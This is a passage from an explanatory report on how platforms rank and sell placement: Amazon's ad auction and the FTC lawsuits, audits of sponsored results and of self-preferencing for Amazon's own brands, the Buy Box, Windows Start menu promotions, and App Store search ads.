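Amazon also reports that about 92% of the Sponsored Products ads it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid. It estimates that advertisers saved more than $8 billion from 2021 to 2025 compared with an auction that ranked ads by bid alone. PPC Land points out that the FTC instead compares prices with those the same auction produced before Amazon added the soft reserve. Both comparisons can be correct, as the first two mats show. If the store ranked them by bid alone, the $3.00 bidder would win and pay $2.00. With relevance and a soft reserve of $1.95, the other maker wins and pays $1.95, which is 5 cents less than the price under bid-only ranking but 15 cents more than the price without the soft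 reserve. Only the FTC's comparison uses the price that Amazon had told advertisers to expect.

According to Amazon's figures, the average cost per click stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, while the average winning bid fell by 50%. The price must therefore have roughly doubled as a share of the winning bid, or risen even more if the figure for bids ignores inflation. This would be expected if many more advertisers were paying their full bid. It also fits Amazon's explanation that relevance was pulling prices down while soft reserves held them up.

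### Whether shoppers paid

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the higher costs "were largely passed on to American consumers". Amazon replies that the complaint contains no evidence that consumer prices rose. It adds that the FTC assumes in its own damages model that sellers passed on none of the cost, and that the proposed compensation would go to advertisers.

Sellers could have passed some of the surcharges on to shoppers. If one click in ten leads to a sale, an extra 15 cents per click adds $1.50 to the cost of each sale made through an ad. The seller can raise its price, advertise less or accept a smaller profit, and a price rise is easier when competitors face the same cost. But Amazon says that conversion rates for individual advertisers rose by more than 24% from 2021 to 2025. With a flat cost per click, a 24% rise would cut the advertising cost of each sale by about 19%. Sellers might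 have paid even less without the surcharges, so this does not settle whether shoppers paid more. The claim about shoppers has much less public evidence than the claim about what Amazon told advertisers.

### "Defects" and the 2023 antitrust case

The FTC's earlier suit, which it filed with a group of states in September 2023, concerns what appears on the page rather than a surcharge on advertisers. In the complaint, which it released with fewer redactions that November, the FTC (2023) alleges that Amazon knowingly filled its search results with irrelevant ads because they were profitable.

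Amazon employees called irrelevant ads in search results "defects". One executive collected examples, including an ad for a Los Angeles Lakers T-shirt in a search for a Seahawks T-shirt, and an ad for buck urine as the first sponsored result for "water bottles". The FTC alleges that Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told executives at a meeting to "accept more defects" so that Amazon could show more ads. Within a year, the share of desktop searches with an ad at the top more than doubled.

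Senior executives allegedly rejected "guardrails" such as a minimum level of relevance, but Amazon eventually added a "cost of defect" to its auction. The complaint does not spell out the calculation, but a simple version would subtract the expected cost of an irrelevant ad from the money it brings in. If showing an ad once earns the store an average of 9 cents, and lost sales from frustrated shoppers cost it 4 cents, the store still gains 5 cents. This kind of charge would remove the worst ads, but it counts a shopper's wasted time only if the store loses a sale as a result.

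The complaint also cites an internal Amazon study, which found that showing more ads "decreases purchase rates and increases search abandonment". Amazon engineers reportedly detected a small short-term fall in the number of customers who bought anything, but the extra advertising revenue far outweighed it. The FTC alleges that Amazon's executives understood this trade-off and accepted it. Microsoft, by contrast, treated the Bing bug described in the first section as an error, even though it also made results worse and raised revenue.

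Amazon called the allegation about defects "grossly misleading and taken out of context" in a statement printed by GeekWire. It said it offers a mix of organic and sponsored results based on factors such as relevance, reviews, price and delivery speed, and that the research firm Kantar had found its ads to be the most useful and relevant to customers. Three words from a meeting are too few to establish what Bezos meant, though the trial may clarify this. The internal studies are harder to explain as a matter of missing context, but many of their figures are redacted in the public version.

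In its complaint, the FTC uses the ads largely as evidence of monopoly power. It reasons that a company with serious competitors would lose customers if it made its search results worse, whereas Amazon's sales kept growing at double-digit rates. That growth could also mean that the ads bothered shoppers less than the FTC believes, or that low prices and fast delivery made up for them.

According to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), the case now centres on pricing rules rather than ads, and those rules allegedly cost American shoppers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon asked the court on 16 October 2026 to dismiss part of the case, according to *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign page on Action Network. The two sides answered each other's requests on 25 November, and replies are due on 23 December. Judge John Chun is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027,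 but Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides have argued over whether delays in a separate California case should push that date back. The judge has not yet decided whether the allegations are true, and he could rule on the pricing rules without deciding whether the ads harmed shoppers.

### An outside audit

Researchers can examine Amazon's search pages without access to its records. For *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024), Dash, Ghosh and colleagues used software to run 4,800 searches on Amazon's American, Indian, German and French sites. They searched for 1,000 terms once on each site. They also repeated 50 popular searches in four different weeks, restricting each to one product category so that Amazon would show more of its organic results. To limit personalisation, they used private browser windows and kept the delivery address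 the same.

The software collected about 2.4 million organic results and 638,000 sponsored ones, so about 21% of all results were sponsored. Dash and colleagues put the share at nearly 30%, apparently because they divided the number of ads by the number of organic results instead of the total. The position of the ads matters more than their share. Two or three ads usually appeared before the first organic result, and at least one did in 91.5% of the unrestricted searches on the American site.

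For each of these top ads, Dash and colleagues looked up where the same product appeared among the organic results. They treated that position as Amazon's own judgement of how relevant the product was. For most searches, the top ads had an average organic rank below 100th. The table covers the 50 repeated searches.

| | US | India | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with an ad above the first organic result | 77.0% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
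| Top ads whose product was not in the first three pages of organic results | 64.6% | 43.7% | 48.4% | 52.6% |
| Searches where the top ads cost more than the top organic results | 70.8% | 77.2% | 80.9% | 74.0% |
| Searches where the top ads had lower customer ratings | 43.5% | 47.3% | 57.3% | 59.9% |

The price gap was often large. Top ads probably cost at least 1.5 times as much as the top organic results in about 45% of all the American searches, and at least twice as much in about 28%. These estimates assume that the published percentages for the size of the gap cover only the searches where the ads cost more. Otherwise the ads would have cost at least 1.2 times as much in 80.7% of the American searches, which is impossible if they cost more in only 70.8%.

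These are listed prices, so a bigger pack counts as a more expensive product. In Dash and colleagues' example search for baby wipes, the four ads averaged $25.80 and the first four organic results averaged $18.83, but wipes come in packs of very different sizes. Amazon's economists similarly found, in a 2018 study quoted by the FTC, that the median sponsored result cost more than the organic results beside it, although the percentage is redacted in the public complaint. They also warned that as ads take up more of the page, customers find it harder to "undo price effects" by moving to cheaper products.

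The ratings tell a milder story. In the United States and India, the top ads had ratings as good as or better than the top organic results in slightly more than half of searches. The audit therefore gives better evidence that ads lead shoppers to more expensive products than that they lead them to bad ones. It recorded no purchases, so it cannot show how many shoppers bought the advertised product instead of scrolling down. (A later section covers how much position affects choice.)

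Shoppers can skip the ads only if they recognise them. Dash and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which almost half of the participants could not tell sponsored results from organic ones. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, asked the FTC to act, arguing in its *Complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, Bureau of Consumer Protection* (2021) that Amazon's ads were not clearly labelled. Amazon answered that its ads always carry "a clear and prominent 'sponsored' label", according to HotHardware's *Why A New FTC Complaint Alleges Amazon Is Deceiving You*.

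### Ads for products nobody has found yet

Amazon's organic ranking learns largely from earlier clicks and purchases, which a new product lacks, so a product can rank low even if it is a good match. Amazon's main argument that its ads help shoppers is that its early search results favoured established items so strongly that they hid newer and sometimes better ones. In the company's example, people searching for USB cables saw cables that had sold well for years, until advertising introduced them to portable chargers. The chargers became popular, which suggests that some shoppers had already wanted them.

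A bid can also contain information that purchase records lack. Suppose two new brands of coffee each earn their sellers $8 per sale, and one in ten people who click will buy. One coffee is good, and its buyers order it twice more. Each new customer is worth $24 to its seller, who can afford up to $2.40 per click. The other coffee disappoints its buyers, who never reorder, so its seller can afford only 80 cents. The auction favours the better coffee before the store has any sales data for either. This works less well for sleeping mats, which people buy once every few years. The seller of a bad mat then earns as much from a customer as the seller of a good one, and the higher bid may come from the seller with the larger margin.

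Dash and colleagues checked whether the ads they found were for little-known products, using the number of customer ratings as a rough measure of past sales. In the 50 repeated searches on the American site, 57.5% of the top ads were for products with at least 1,000 ratings, while the median product in the American data had 57. Much of the advertising therefore promoted products that many shoppers had already found. But the top organic results may have had even more ratings than the ads above them, and some of the other 42.5% of top ads may have offered the kind of discovery that Amazon describes.

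Amazon also estimates that, compared with ranking ads by bid alone, its focus on relevance makes shoppers 58% more likely to see ads for products they would consider clicking on or buying. This doesn't show whether a page with these ads is better for shoppers than one with fewer ads or none.

Advertising can also raise a product's organic ranking if the clicks it gets from appearing first as an ad count toward that ranking. This can help a promising new product establish itself or a large seller stay on top.

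### Fewer ads can earn more

A company can also use A/B tests to choose the number of ads on a page, called the ad load. Short tests favour more ads, because the extra clicks come immediately while users take time to learn that the ads are not worth reading. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google described a way to measure this learning in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015). Google showed two randomly chosen groups of search users different ads for a period, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned.

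People who had seen or clicked on poor ads became less likely to click on ads in general, which the researchers called "ads blindness". Good ads had the opposite effect. Google used the results to give ad quality more weight in its auction, and it halved the ad load on its mobile search pages. The researchers concluded that showing fewer ads could leave long-run revenue unchanged or increase it.

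Suppose a page shows four ads, which get 3, 2, 0.8 and 0.7 clicks per 100 searches, for a total of 6.5. Removing the last two leaves 5 clicks, and a test lasting a few weeks would show a loss of about 23%. If users gradually came to trust the remaining ads and clicked on them 30% more often, the total would return to 6.5 with half as many ads.

Amazon reportedly concluded that advertising revenue outweighed the lost purchases, but its staff said this applied to "the short term". The result might differ in a longer test, though Amazon stands to lose less from ads blindness than Google does. Google earns nothing from a search user who ignores every ad, whereas Amazon still earns a commission or a retail margin when a shopper skips the ads and buys an organic result.

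## Ranking a retailer's own products

A store that sells its own products alongside other companies' earns a retail margin on its own and a commission on the others. The two are seldom equal, so the store has a reason to care which products people buy. Suppose it makes $3.00 on its own $10 pack of batteries and takes a 15% commission, or $1.80, on a rival's $12 pack. It then earns $1.20 more each time it steers a shopper to its own pack. But if the rival also pays advertising and warehouse fees that add $1.50 of profit per sale, the store earns $3.30 on the rival's pack and has a reason to favor that one instead.

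Self-preferencing means that a platform ranks its own products above rivals' products that would otherwise rank as high. Amazon has an incentive to do this, as do Apple and Google with their own apps, which the next section covers. Amazon owns brands such as Amazon Basics and also resells other companies' brands, often in competition with smaller sellers of the identical item. It could favour itself in search results, in the links to related items on a product's page, or in the choice of default seller when several offer the same product. The 2019 report on profit in Amazon's search ranking did not establish how much Amazon's own brands had gained, but outside researchers have tried to measure their advantage.

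### Comparing similar products

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record the 228,281 results that 184 American shoppers saw in 3,019 of their own searches. In searches that returned at least one Amazon brand, Amazon's products ranked 33rd on average and the others 43rd.

This gap alone does not show favouritism. The Amazon products cost $26 on average and the others $38, and they had more than twice as many customer ratings. A ranking that ignored brands but rewarded low prices and popularity would also have put Amazon's products higher. The researchers therefore compared products within the same search, using a formula of this kind:

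position = a × (Amazon brand) + b × (sponsored) + effects of price, ratings, delivery, availability and relevance + error

Here a is the number of places that being an Amazon brand moves a product, with everything else in the formula held constant. A negative number means closer to the top. Adding the product details changed a from −6.2 to −3.8, so differences such as price and ratings account for 2.4 of the 6.2 places. The remaining 3.8 places are nearly 60% of the boost a product gets from being sponsored. Well-known brands such as Duracell had an advantage of only 0.7 places, too small to distinguish from chance, so shoppers' preference for familiar names is unlikely to explain the result.

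The remaining gap could overstate favouritism, because Amazon has data the researchers lacked on how often people click on and buy each product. If shoppers like Amazon's batteries more than the price and ratings would suggest, a neutral ranking would place them higher. The gap could also understate favouritism, because a product that has spent years near the top collects more sales and therefore more ratings. Adjusting for ratings may then count the results of past favouritism as merit.

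The researchers later used data on people's choices to reduce the first of these problems. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) reports that Amazon's brands ranked about 4 places above products that looked similar on the search page. The gap fell to about 2 places once the researchers also accounted for each product's appeal, inferred from participants' choices.

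### Why the audits disagree

The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies, had reached a stronger conclusion in *Amazon Puts Its Own "Brands" First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021). Its reporters ran 3,492 popular searches in January 2021 without logging in and examined the first page of results, as they explain in *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its Brands in Search Results* (2021). They trained software to predict which product would come first. The Markup reported that predictions based on whether a product was an Amazon brand or exclusive to Amazon were right about seven times in ten, while those based on star ratings or the number of reviews were little better than a coin toss. Amazon had told Congress in 2019 that it did not consider whether it owned a brand when ranking search results.

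In a survey of 1,000 American adults that The Markup commissioned, only 17% assumed that Amazon put its own products first, and half expected the first unsponsored result to be the cheapest, best rated or bestselling. Farronato and colleagues found Amazon's brands to be about 30% cheaper than similar products, so some may have deserved to rank above rivals with better ratings. The Markup's category of Amazon products was wider than the one in the later studies because it included brands that other companies own but sell only through Amazon.

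*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) found almost no evidence of favouritism by Amazon. Its first comparison tests whether the same product is more visible in search when Amazon is its default seller, which removes differences in product quality. The second compares Amazon Basics products with similar private-label goods from other sellers. These are closer substitutes than the full range of products in a search, which may explain part of the disagreement between studies. The gap that Farronato and colleagues measured also shrank as their comparisons became closer.

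In *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, Waldfogel (2024) looked for a change in rankings over time, which avoided the need to find perfectly matched products. If Amazon's brands suddenly move down while the products stay the same, the way Amazon ranks them has probably changed. Waldfogel ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from June 2023 to March 2024 and collected more than 8 million listings. At first, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than other products with similar prices and ratings. In October 2023, this advantage fell to about 20 places, and the number of Amazon's products in roughly the top 30 fell by about half.

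Other common brands, including Logitech and Ziploc, kept their usual positions. About a quarter of the change came from the same Amazon products ranking lower, and the rest from changes in which Amazon products appeared on the first three pages. Amazon was also discontinuing some of its brands at the time, but Waldfogel found the same drop among products that remained on sale.

The drop came a month after the EU named Amazon a "gatekeeper" under its Digital Markets Act, which bans such platforms from ranking their own products more favourably. The FTC had also just sued Amazon, alleging that its results favoured its own products even when it knew that competing ones were better, according to The Markup's *Amazon Ranks Its Own Products First, FTC Lawsuit Says* (2023). The drop appeared in Europe, the United States and elsewhere at about the same time. The timing suggests, but does not prove,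 that Amazon was responding to regulators.

Amazon told the European Commission in March 2024 that its ranking processes "operate in an unbiased manner". Waldfogel points out that, if so, the previous summer's ranking, which favoured Amazon's brands more, must have been biased. Alternatively, the earlier ranking may have been right, and Amazon may now place its brands lower than shoppers would like. Waldfogel does not rule this out, and treats only the change in ranking, not the original 30 places, as evidence about self-preferencing.

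Part of the difference between 30 places and 4 comes from the length of the lists. Waldfogel examined about 150 results per search, so 30 places is a fifth of the list. The American shoppers saw an average of 76 results, so 3.8 places is a twentieth. Waldfogel could also control for fewer product details, and most of the searches in that study were on sites outside the United States.

### Links to related items

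Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) examined the links between product pages on Amazon's Indian site in *When the Umpire is also a Player*, three years before their audit of Amazon's search ads. Their software started from one product and followed the links until it found no new ones, covering 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries. It recorded organic links, listed under "Customers who viewed this item also viewed", separately from sponsored ones. The table shows how many other products' pages linked to the average product.

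| | Organic links | Sponsored links |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon-brand batteries | 46 | 520 |
| Other batteries | 11 | 9 |
| Amazon-brand backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Other backpacks | 34 | 52 |

*Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) also reports that only 17 of the batteries were Amazon's own, yet about half of all battery pages carried a sponsored link to at least one of them.

To compare similar products, Dash and colleagues estimated how the number of links varied with a product's rating and popularity, its seller's rating and whether Amazon handled delivery. By their estimates, an Amazon battery got about 2.6 times as many organic links as a comparable rival and about 15 times as many sponsored ones. An Amazon backpack got twice as many sponsored links but 17% fewer organic ones. Organic links come from what shoppers looked at, so this suggests the advertising promoted backpacks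 that shoppers had shown no special interest in. However, the estimates don't account for price, and low prices could explain some of the attention to the batteries.

Whether Amazon's heavy advertising of its own products is self-preferencing depends on what it pays for the ads, since any seller can buy them and more than half of the other companies' products had no sponsored links at all. When Congress asked whether it gave its own brands free space, Amazon replied that it decides how to use the space by what customers will find most helpful, and that it gives up advertising fees when it uses the space itself. If the best outside bidder would have paid $1.80 for a click, Amazon loses that $1.80 by using the space for its own batteries. But a rival has to pay for the click out of its margin on the sale, whereas Amazon can set its own terms and may know what the others are bidding.

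### The Buy Box

When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon shows them all on one page but selects one offer for the main purchase button, called the Buy Box. Most purchases go through it. Amazon is the only seller of its own brands, so it competes with other sellers for the Buy Box only on other companies' products. Suppose Amazon offers a kettle for $30 with next-day delivery, a second seller offers the same kettle for $28.50 with equally good service, and a third charges $27 but takes a week to deliver. Many buyers would reasonably choose Amazon over the third seller. But if Amazon also selects its own offer over the second seller's, each buyer who accepts the default pays $1.50 more for the same kettle and equally good service.

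During its search investigation, The Markup noticed that Amazon rarely lost the Buy Box for a product once it held it. In The Markup's *When Amazon Takes the Buy Box, It Doesn't Give It Up* (2021), Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who reviewed the investigation's methods, suggested that automated pricing might partly explain this. Software that matches every competitor's price could keep Amazon in the box even if the selection were unbiased. Wilson also thought that sellers were turning to brands only they could sell, which moves the competition from the Buy Box to the search ranking.

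Price records from 2017 and 2018 for four kinds of goods, including microwaves and luggage, show that when Amazon and another seller charged the same, the Buy Box favoured Amazon at some prices and its competitor at others. Sellers with poor reputations could not win the box even at much lower prices. This protects buyers from bad service but makes some cheap offers harder to find.

The European Commission investigated the Buy Box and Amazon's use of data about other sellers. In November 2020, it took the preliminary view that Amazon was dominant in providing marketplace services to other sellers in France and Germany (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2022). It also provisionally found that the rules for the Buy Box and for Prime, Amazon's membership programme, unduly favoured Amazon's own retail business (*European Commission accepts commitments from Amazon to end marketplace and Buy Box*,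 2022).

The Commission closed both investigations in December 2022 by making Amazon's promises legally binding. The decision did not establish that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised to choose the Buy Box offer without bias and to display a second competing offer where relevant, according to *Commission antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice* (2022), a statement by the European consumer organisation BEUC. Amazon also promised to stop using other sellers' private data to benefit its own retail business. RTTNews' *EC Accepts Amazon's Commitments On E-Commerce Marketplace* (2022) reported that the promise about data covered algorithms as well as employees, and that Amazon was to carry out the commitments by June 2023.

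In the kettle example, an unbiased rule would put the $28.50 offer in the box, and the second display might show the slower $27 one. The second display helps only shoppers who look beyond the default. Even under equal rules, other sellers may not win more often, because Amazon may still have the fastest delivery. The commitments covered seller data, the Buy Box and Prime, but not the order of search results. The wider ban came with the Digital Markets Act and now applies to all gatekeepers, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining self-preferencing*. Waldfogel's data cover search positions, so they do not show whether smaller sellers won the Buy Box more often after June 2023.

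### What shoppers lose without Amazon's brands

Supermarkets have long sold their own brands and given them good places on the shelf. These brands typically cost 20% to 30% less than name brands, according to *Private Labels Are Beneficial; Congress Shouldn't Prevent Retailers From Self-Preferencing* (2022), a report by the think tank ITIF. A cheap own brand can also force competitors to lower their prices. Own brands account for almost 20% of products sold in physical shops, but they made up only 2.5% of Amazon purchases by participants in Farronato and colleagues' later experiment.

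That experiment tested what happens when Amazon's brands are hidden. In 2023, the researchers recruited frequent Amazon shoppers, 1,549 of whom completed the main task of adding products from six categories, such as batteries or paper towels, to a wish list. To give participants a reason to choose things they wanted, one in three received an item from their list and the rest of a $50 budget as a gift card. A browser extension hid Amazon's brands from one randomly chosen group and hid the same number of products at random from another. A third group saw the ordinary site.

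Amazon's brands made up 9% of choices on the ordinary site and 2% when the extension hid them, though shoppers could still find some through old orders. Shoppers with these brands hidden chose products with similar prices, star ratings and delivery, but with about 19,000 customer ratings on average instead of 28,000. They did not search more or visit other stores more often. The experiment was too small to rule out some effect on spending. Only about 8 choices in 100 changed, so even if each replacement had cost $6 more, the average price would have risen by less than 50 cents.

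Farronato and colleagues then used the choices to build a model of demand and estimate consumer surplus. The table shows their results for categories in which Amazon has its own brands.

| Change to the store | Consumer surplus per search | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.22 | |
| Remove Amazon's brands | $3.04 | −5.5% |
| Remove them but hold other prices fixed | $3.06 | −4.9% |
| Remove as many products at random | $3.11 | −3.2% |

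Shoppers lose 18 cents per search when Amazon's brands are removed, and only about 2 cents of that comes from higher prices for other products. So the brands mainly help the people who want to buy them, and the experiment gives little support to the idea that they hold down prices across the store. Removing products at random costs shoppers 11 cents, because in this kind of model every product is somebody's favourite and losing any of them does some harm. So about 7 cents of the loss is specific to Amazon's brands. The losses were largest for acid reducers and batteries, and smallest for umbrellas and moisturisers.

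The model also estimates what would happen if Amazon moved its brands down 4 places, enough to remove their unexplained advantage over similar-looking products. Consumer surplus would fall by 0.33%, or about 1 cent per search. Moving them down 2 places would also reduce it slightly. Some shoppers strongly prefer these brands and would have to look further for them, while others would gain little because the alternatives are very similar. Both estimates assume that every Amazon product moves down by the same number of places, so they do not show what would happen if Amazon demoted only the products that had ranked too high.

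The dollar amounts depend on assumptions. The researchers could not measure from their data how strongly buyers respond to prices, so they used a figure from other research: a 1% price rise reduces a product's sales by about 5%. Their universities funded the work. Fradkin became an Amazon employee in August 2025, after the three had completed it.

On these estimates, a ban on self-preferencing would make almost no difference to shoppers in the short run, so the argument for one must rest on its effects on other companies. A battery maker that expects Amazon to rank its own product higher may never develop a better battery, and shoppers would not know they had missed it. The experiment followed people for about eight weeks, in categories that already had many good alternatives, and in its model sellers could change prices but not introduce new products.

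## Suggestions in operating systems and app stores

People who dislike the suggestions in Windows or on an iPhone can't switch as easily as shoppers can switch online stores. They have already paid for the device, and leaving means buying another one, moving files and replacing apps. Phone users also have few alternatives. Apple's iOS and Google's Android run 90% to 100% of British smartphones, according to National Technology News' *Apple and Google agree app store commitments with CMA*.

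In Hagiu and Jullien's theory, a platform that charges an entrance fee steers its users less, because it loses a fee with every user it drives away. But the maker of an operating system collects much of its fee before the user sees any suggestions. Suppose a promotion earns $3 a year per user, people replace their computers every five years, and a user who stays is worth another $100 at that point. The promotion brings in $15 per user over the five years, so it loses money only if it drives away more than 15% of users at the next purchase.

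Visitors to a store also expect to see things for sale, but people open the Start menu to find a program or document they already have. A suggestion for something new gets in the way. Suppose a menu has room for six items, and an app promotion replaces the file in sixth place. If the user wants that file 3% of the time and needs ten seconds to find it elsewhere, the user loses ten minutes over 2,000 uses of the menu. The promotion may still be worthwhile if it leads the user to a good app.

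### App promotions in the Start menu

Windows 10 suggested apps in its Start menu. Users could uninstall the promoted apps and turn the suggestions off, but many objected to seeing apps they had shown no interest in, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11 doesn't have enough ads, says Microsoft's latest plan*. A new installation of Windows 11 comes with several apps pinned to the Start menu, many of which are not installed until the user clicks their icons.

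The "Recommended" section lower in the Windows Start menu at first showed only the user's own items, such as recent files and newly installed apps. In April 2024, a Windows enthusiast who posts as PhantomOfEarth noticed that Microsoft had reworded the setting for this section in a test version of Windows. The new text replaced "shortcuts" and "new apps" with "app promotions", which some earlier test versions had called ads.

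A few days later, Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 22635.3495 (Beta Channel)* (2024) described the same feature as recommendations "to help you discover great apps". Microsoft tested it with volunteers in the United States and excluded computers managed by organisations. It may have done so because it expected businesses to find the promotions unwelcome, or because many employers prefer to choose their staff's software themselves.

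Microsoft began sending the feature to ordinary users later that month, with the promotions turned on by default. The company said the apps came from a small set of curated developers, and its example showed the password manager 1Password beside the user's recent apps and documents. Trusted Reviews' *Windows 11 Start menu ads now rolling out* noted that it was unclear whether Microsoft had chosen the apps editorially or was being paid to show them. If developers paid, these were sponsored results under a heading that had previously referred to things the user had used.

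People disagree about what counts as an advertisement. In a poll cited by Windows Central, 52% of participants thought that a Start menu prompt to back up files to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, was an advertisement.

### How much of this is learned

The word "curated" suggests that people at Microsoft chose the developers. If so, they did candidate retrieval by hand. The same 2024 update added the user's most frequently used apps to the section, the technology site Thurrott reported. To choose those, Windows only needs to count how often the user opens each app. In its description of the promotions, Microsoft does not explain how it decides which of the curated apps each user sees.

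According to Microsoft's *Privacy settings for Recommendations & offers in Windows 11*, turning on the "Personalized offers" setting lets the company use information about a person's device and how they use it to personalise tips, ads and recommendations. This information includes diagnostic data, the technical records that Windows sends to Microsoft. The company combines it with account information and data from its other products.

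The setting used to be called "Tailored experiences" and sat on a page about diagnostic data. TechRadar's *Windows 11's new Recommendations and Offers page might give you more say* said its new location would make it much easier to find. According to an earlier description quoted in gHacks' *How to block Windows 11 from using Diagnostic Data to show Ads*, the setting did not use information about the websites people visit.

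With Tailored Experiences turned off, users still see recommendations, tips and offers, but these "may be less relevant", according to Microsoft's instructions for administrators, reproduced in The Windows Club's *Turn on or off Tailored Experiences*. For example, someone who edits video might be offered extra storage with the setting on and a games subscription with it off. To remove app promotions from the Start menu, users have to change a separate setting under Personalization.

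Another setting controls the advertising ID, a number that lets app developers and their advertising networks recognise the same person across apps. The setting does not cover other methods that Microsoft or outside companies use to target ads.

Microsoft could use the same data to train a model to predict which tip will save someone time or which subscription they are likely to buy, so the data alone does not show the model's objective. Microsoft's stated goal, to "enhance your Windows experiences", is broad enough to cover both.

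### Cleaner search results and a new billing prompt

The Windows search box looks for apps, files and settings on the computer, but also shows web results and suggestions from Microsoft's store. On 13 July 2026, Microsoft's *Improving Windows Search Box, with less clutter and more control* (2026) announced a test version without promotional content in the web results. Those results would now show the most relevant answer "instead of first showing related products and promotions", which implies that the earlier version had put promotions ahead of the best answer.

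A new setting lets testers choose whether web and store suggestions appear. The software also labels each result more clearly as an app, setting, file, web page or store suggestion. It more reliably puts the user's own items first when they match the search better, and it handles typing errors, so "utlook" finds Outlook. These changes bring the search box closer to its stated purpose of helping people find things.

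Microsoft made these changes although few users were likely to abandon Windows over a search box. It attributed them to feedback, and they were part of a public commitment it had made in March to improve the quality of Windows. Complaints can therefore restrain the maker of an operating system to some extent even when users cannot easily leave.

Microsoft released the July version gradually, and only to volunteers in its Experimental channel. On 31 July, Microsoft said in *Windows quality* (2026) that this and other improvements would start to reach Windows 11 computers more broadly in the autumn. It is unclear whether the search changes had reached all users by early December.

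Another test added a prompt for some subscribers to Microsoft 365, which includes Word and Excel, to turn on recurring billing. Windows Central's *Microsoft just found another way to cram an ad into Windows 11* reported on 27 October 2026 that the prompt would appear in the Start menu and on two pages of the Settings app. Microsoft says the feature makes it easier for subscribers "to manage their subscriptions in Windows" without opening a separate web page. Sean Endicott, who wrote the article, counts anything that nudges users towards paying as an ad, though he acknowledges that this prompt differs from an invitation to buy a new subscription.

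Choosing who sees this prompt requires only a check for subscribers whose recurring billing is off, not a learned model. The prompt will help some of them, who would otherwise forget to renew and lose access to the apps. But others turned recurring billing off on purpose, which shows what they want more clearly than most clicks do. Microsoft's announcement describes how to turn recurring billing back on in Settings but does not mention turning it off there.

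Suppose ten people accept the prompt. Six of them had planned to renew anyway, so the prompt saves them a few minutes each. The other four had planned to leave and end up paying for another year of a subscription they barely use. If Microsoft judges the prompt by how many people turn on billing, it will count all ten as successes.

### Apple's advertising places

An app store is a more natural place than a Start menu to discover new things, since people go there to get apps. Apple says its unpaid search results are meant to help users "discover the best apps for their needs". It also sells ads in four parts of the App Store, according to its *Ad Placements*.

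The most prominent placement is on the Today tab, the store's front page, which more than half a billion people visit each week. Others are at the top of the suggestions on the Search tab, in the search results, and at the bottom of other apps' product pages. Search is especially valuable because nearly 65% of downloads come directly after a search.

Developers choose keywords for search ads and bid on them. Apple recommends separate campaigns for a developer's own brand, its category, its competitors and general discovery, so a developer can try to appear above a rival when someone searches for the rival's name. Apple said in 2019 that most App Store searches were for exact app titles. An ad is less likely to help in those searches because the user has already named the app they want, although a few may prefer the advertised alternative.

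Developers may also pay for customers who were already looking for them. Suppose 100 people search for an app by name and 90 would download it from the unpaid result. If its developer buys the ad above that result at $1 per tap and 60 people tap it, the developer pays $60 and may gain no new customers. If a rival would otherwise have bought the ad and won over ten of the 90, the developer has paid $60 to keep those ten.

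Apple says it keeps irrelevant apps out of the auction. In December 2025, AppleInsider quoted Apple's notice to advertisers, which said that such an app would not appear "regardless of how much you may be willing to pay". For apps that qualify, Apple considers both relevance and bids. It has not published a formula, but the table uses invented figures to show how one could work for the search "vacation planner", if Apple required a relevance of at least 0.03 and then multiplied relevance by the bid.

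| App | Bid per tap | Relevance | Bid × relevance | Allowed into the auction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | $2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Hotel-booking app | $5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Casino game | $20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | No |

The minimum excludes the casino game, which would have won on score alone. The hotel app then beats the trip planner because of its higher bid, although the trip planner fits the search better. Apple's rule protects users from the worst ads but doesn't ensure that they see the most relevant one. Apple says it has the kind of safeguard that Amazon's executives allegedly rejected.

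The December notice also announced additional ads for 2026, among the search results as well as at the top. Developers cannot choose or pay for a particular position, and Apple's billing stays the same. Adegbola, in *Apple will add more App Store search ads*, describes the new positions as "driven by relevance – not higher bids", but this is only partly true if Apple still weighs bids among the apps that qualify.

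More ads give developers, including those whose new apps have few downloads, additional chances to reach people. They also push unpaid results further down a small screen. In 2019, an iPhone typically showed just two apps after a search before the user had to scroll, and one of them was an ad.

### Apple's own apps at the top

That year, two newspapers examined how often Apple's own apps came first among the unpaid results. The Wall Street Journal's investigation, by Tripp Mickle, appears in full in Low (2019), *Research*. Over two days in June, the Journal ran more than 600 searches on six iPhones, using at least three common keywords for each of about 40 Apple apps. For maps, these were "maps", "directions" and "navigation". Apple's apps came first in more than 60% of all searches, and in 95% of searches related to apps that make money through sales or subscriptions, such as Music and Books.

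*How Apple's Apps Topped Rivals in the App Store It Controls*, in The New York Times, used data on about 60,000 search terms from Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm. On 21 August 2019, Apple's apps ranked first for 735 of them, or just over 1%. This is compatible with the Journal's finding, because the Journal deliberately picked searches for which Apple had a suitable app, while most of the terms in Sensor Tower's list were obscure. The 735 terms included many common ones, such as "music", "news", "books", "TV" and "maps".

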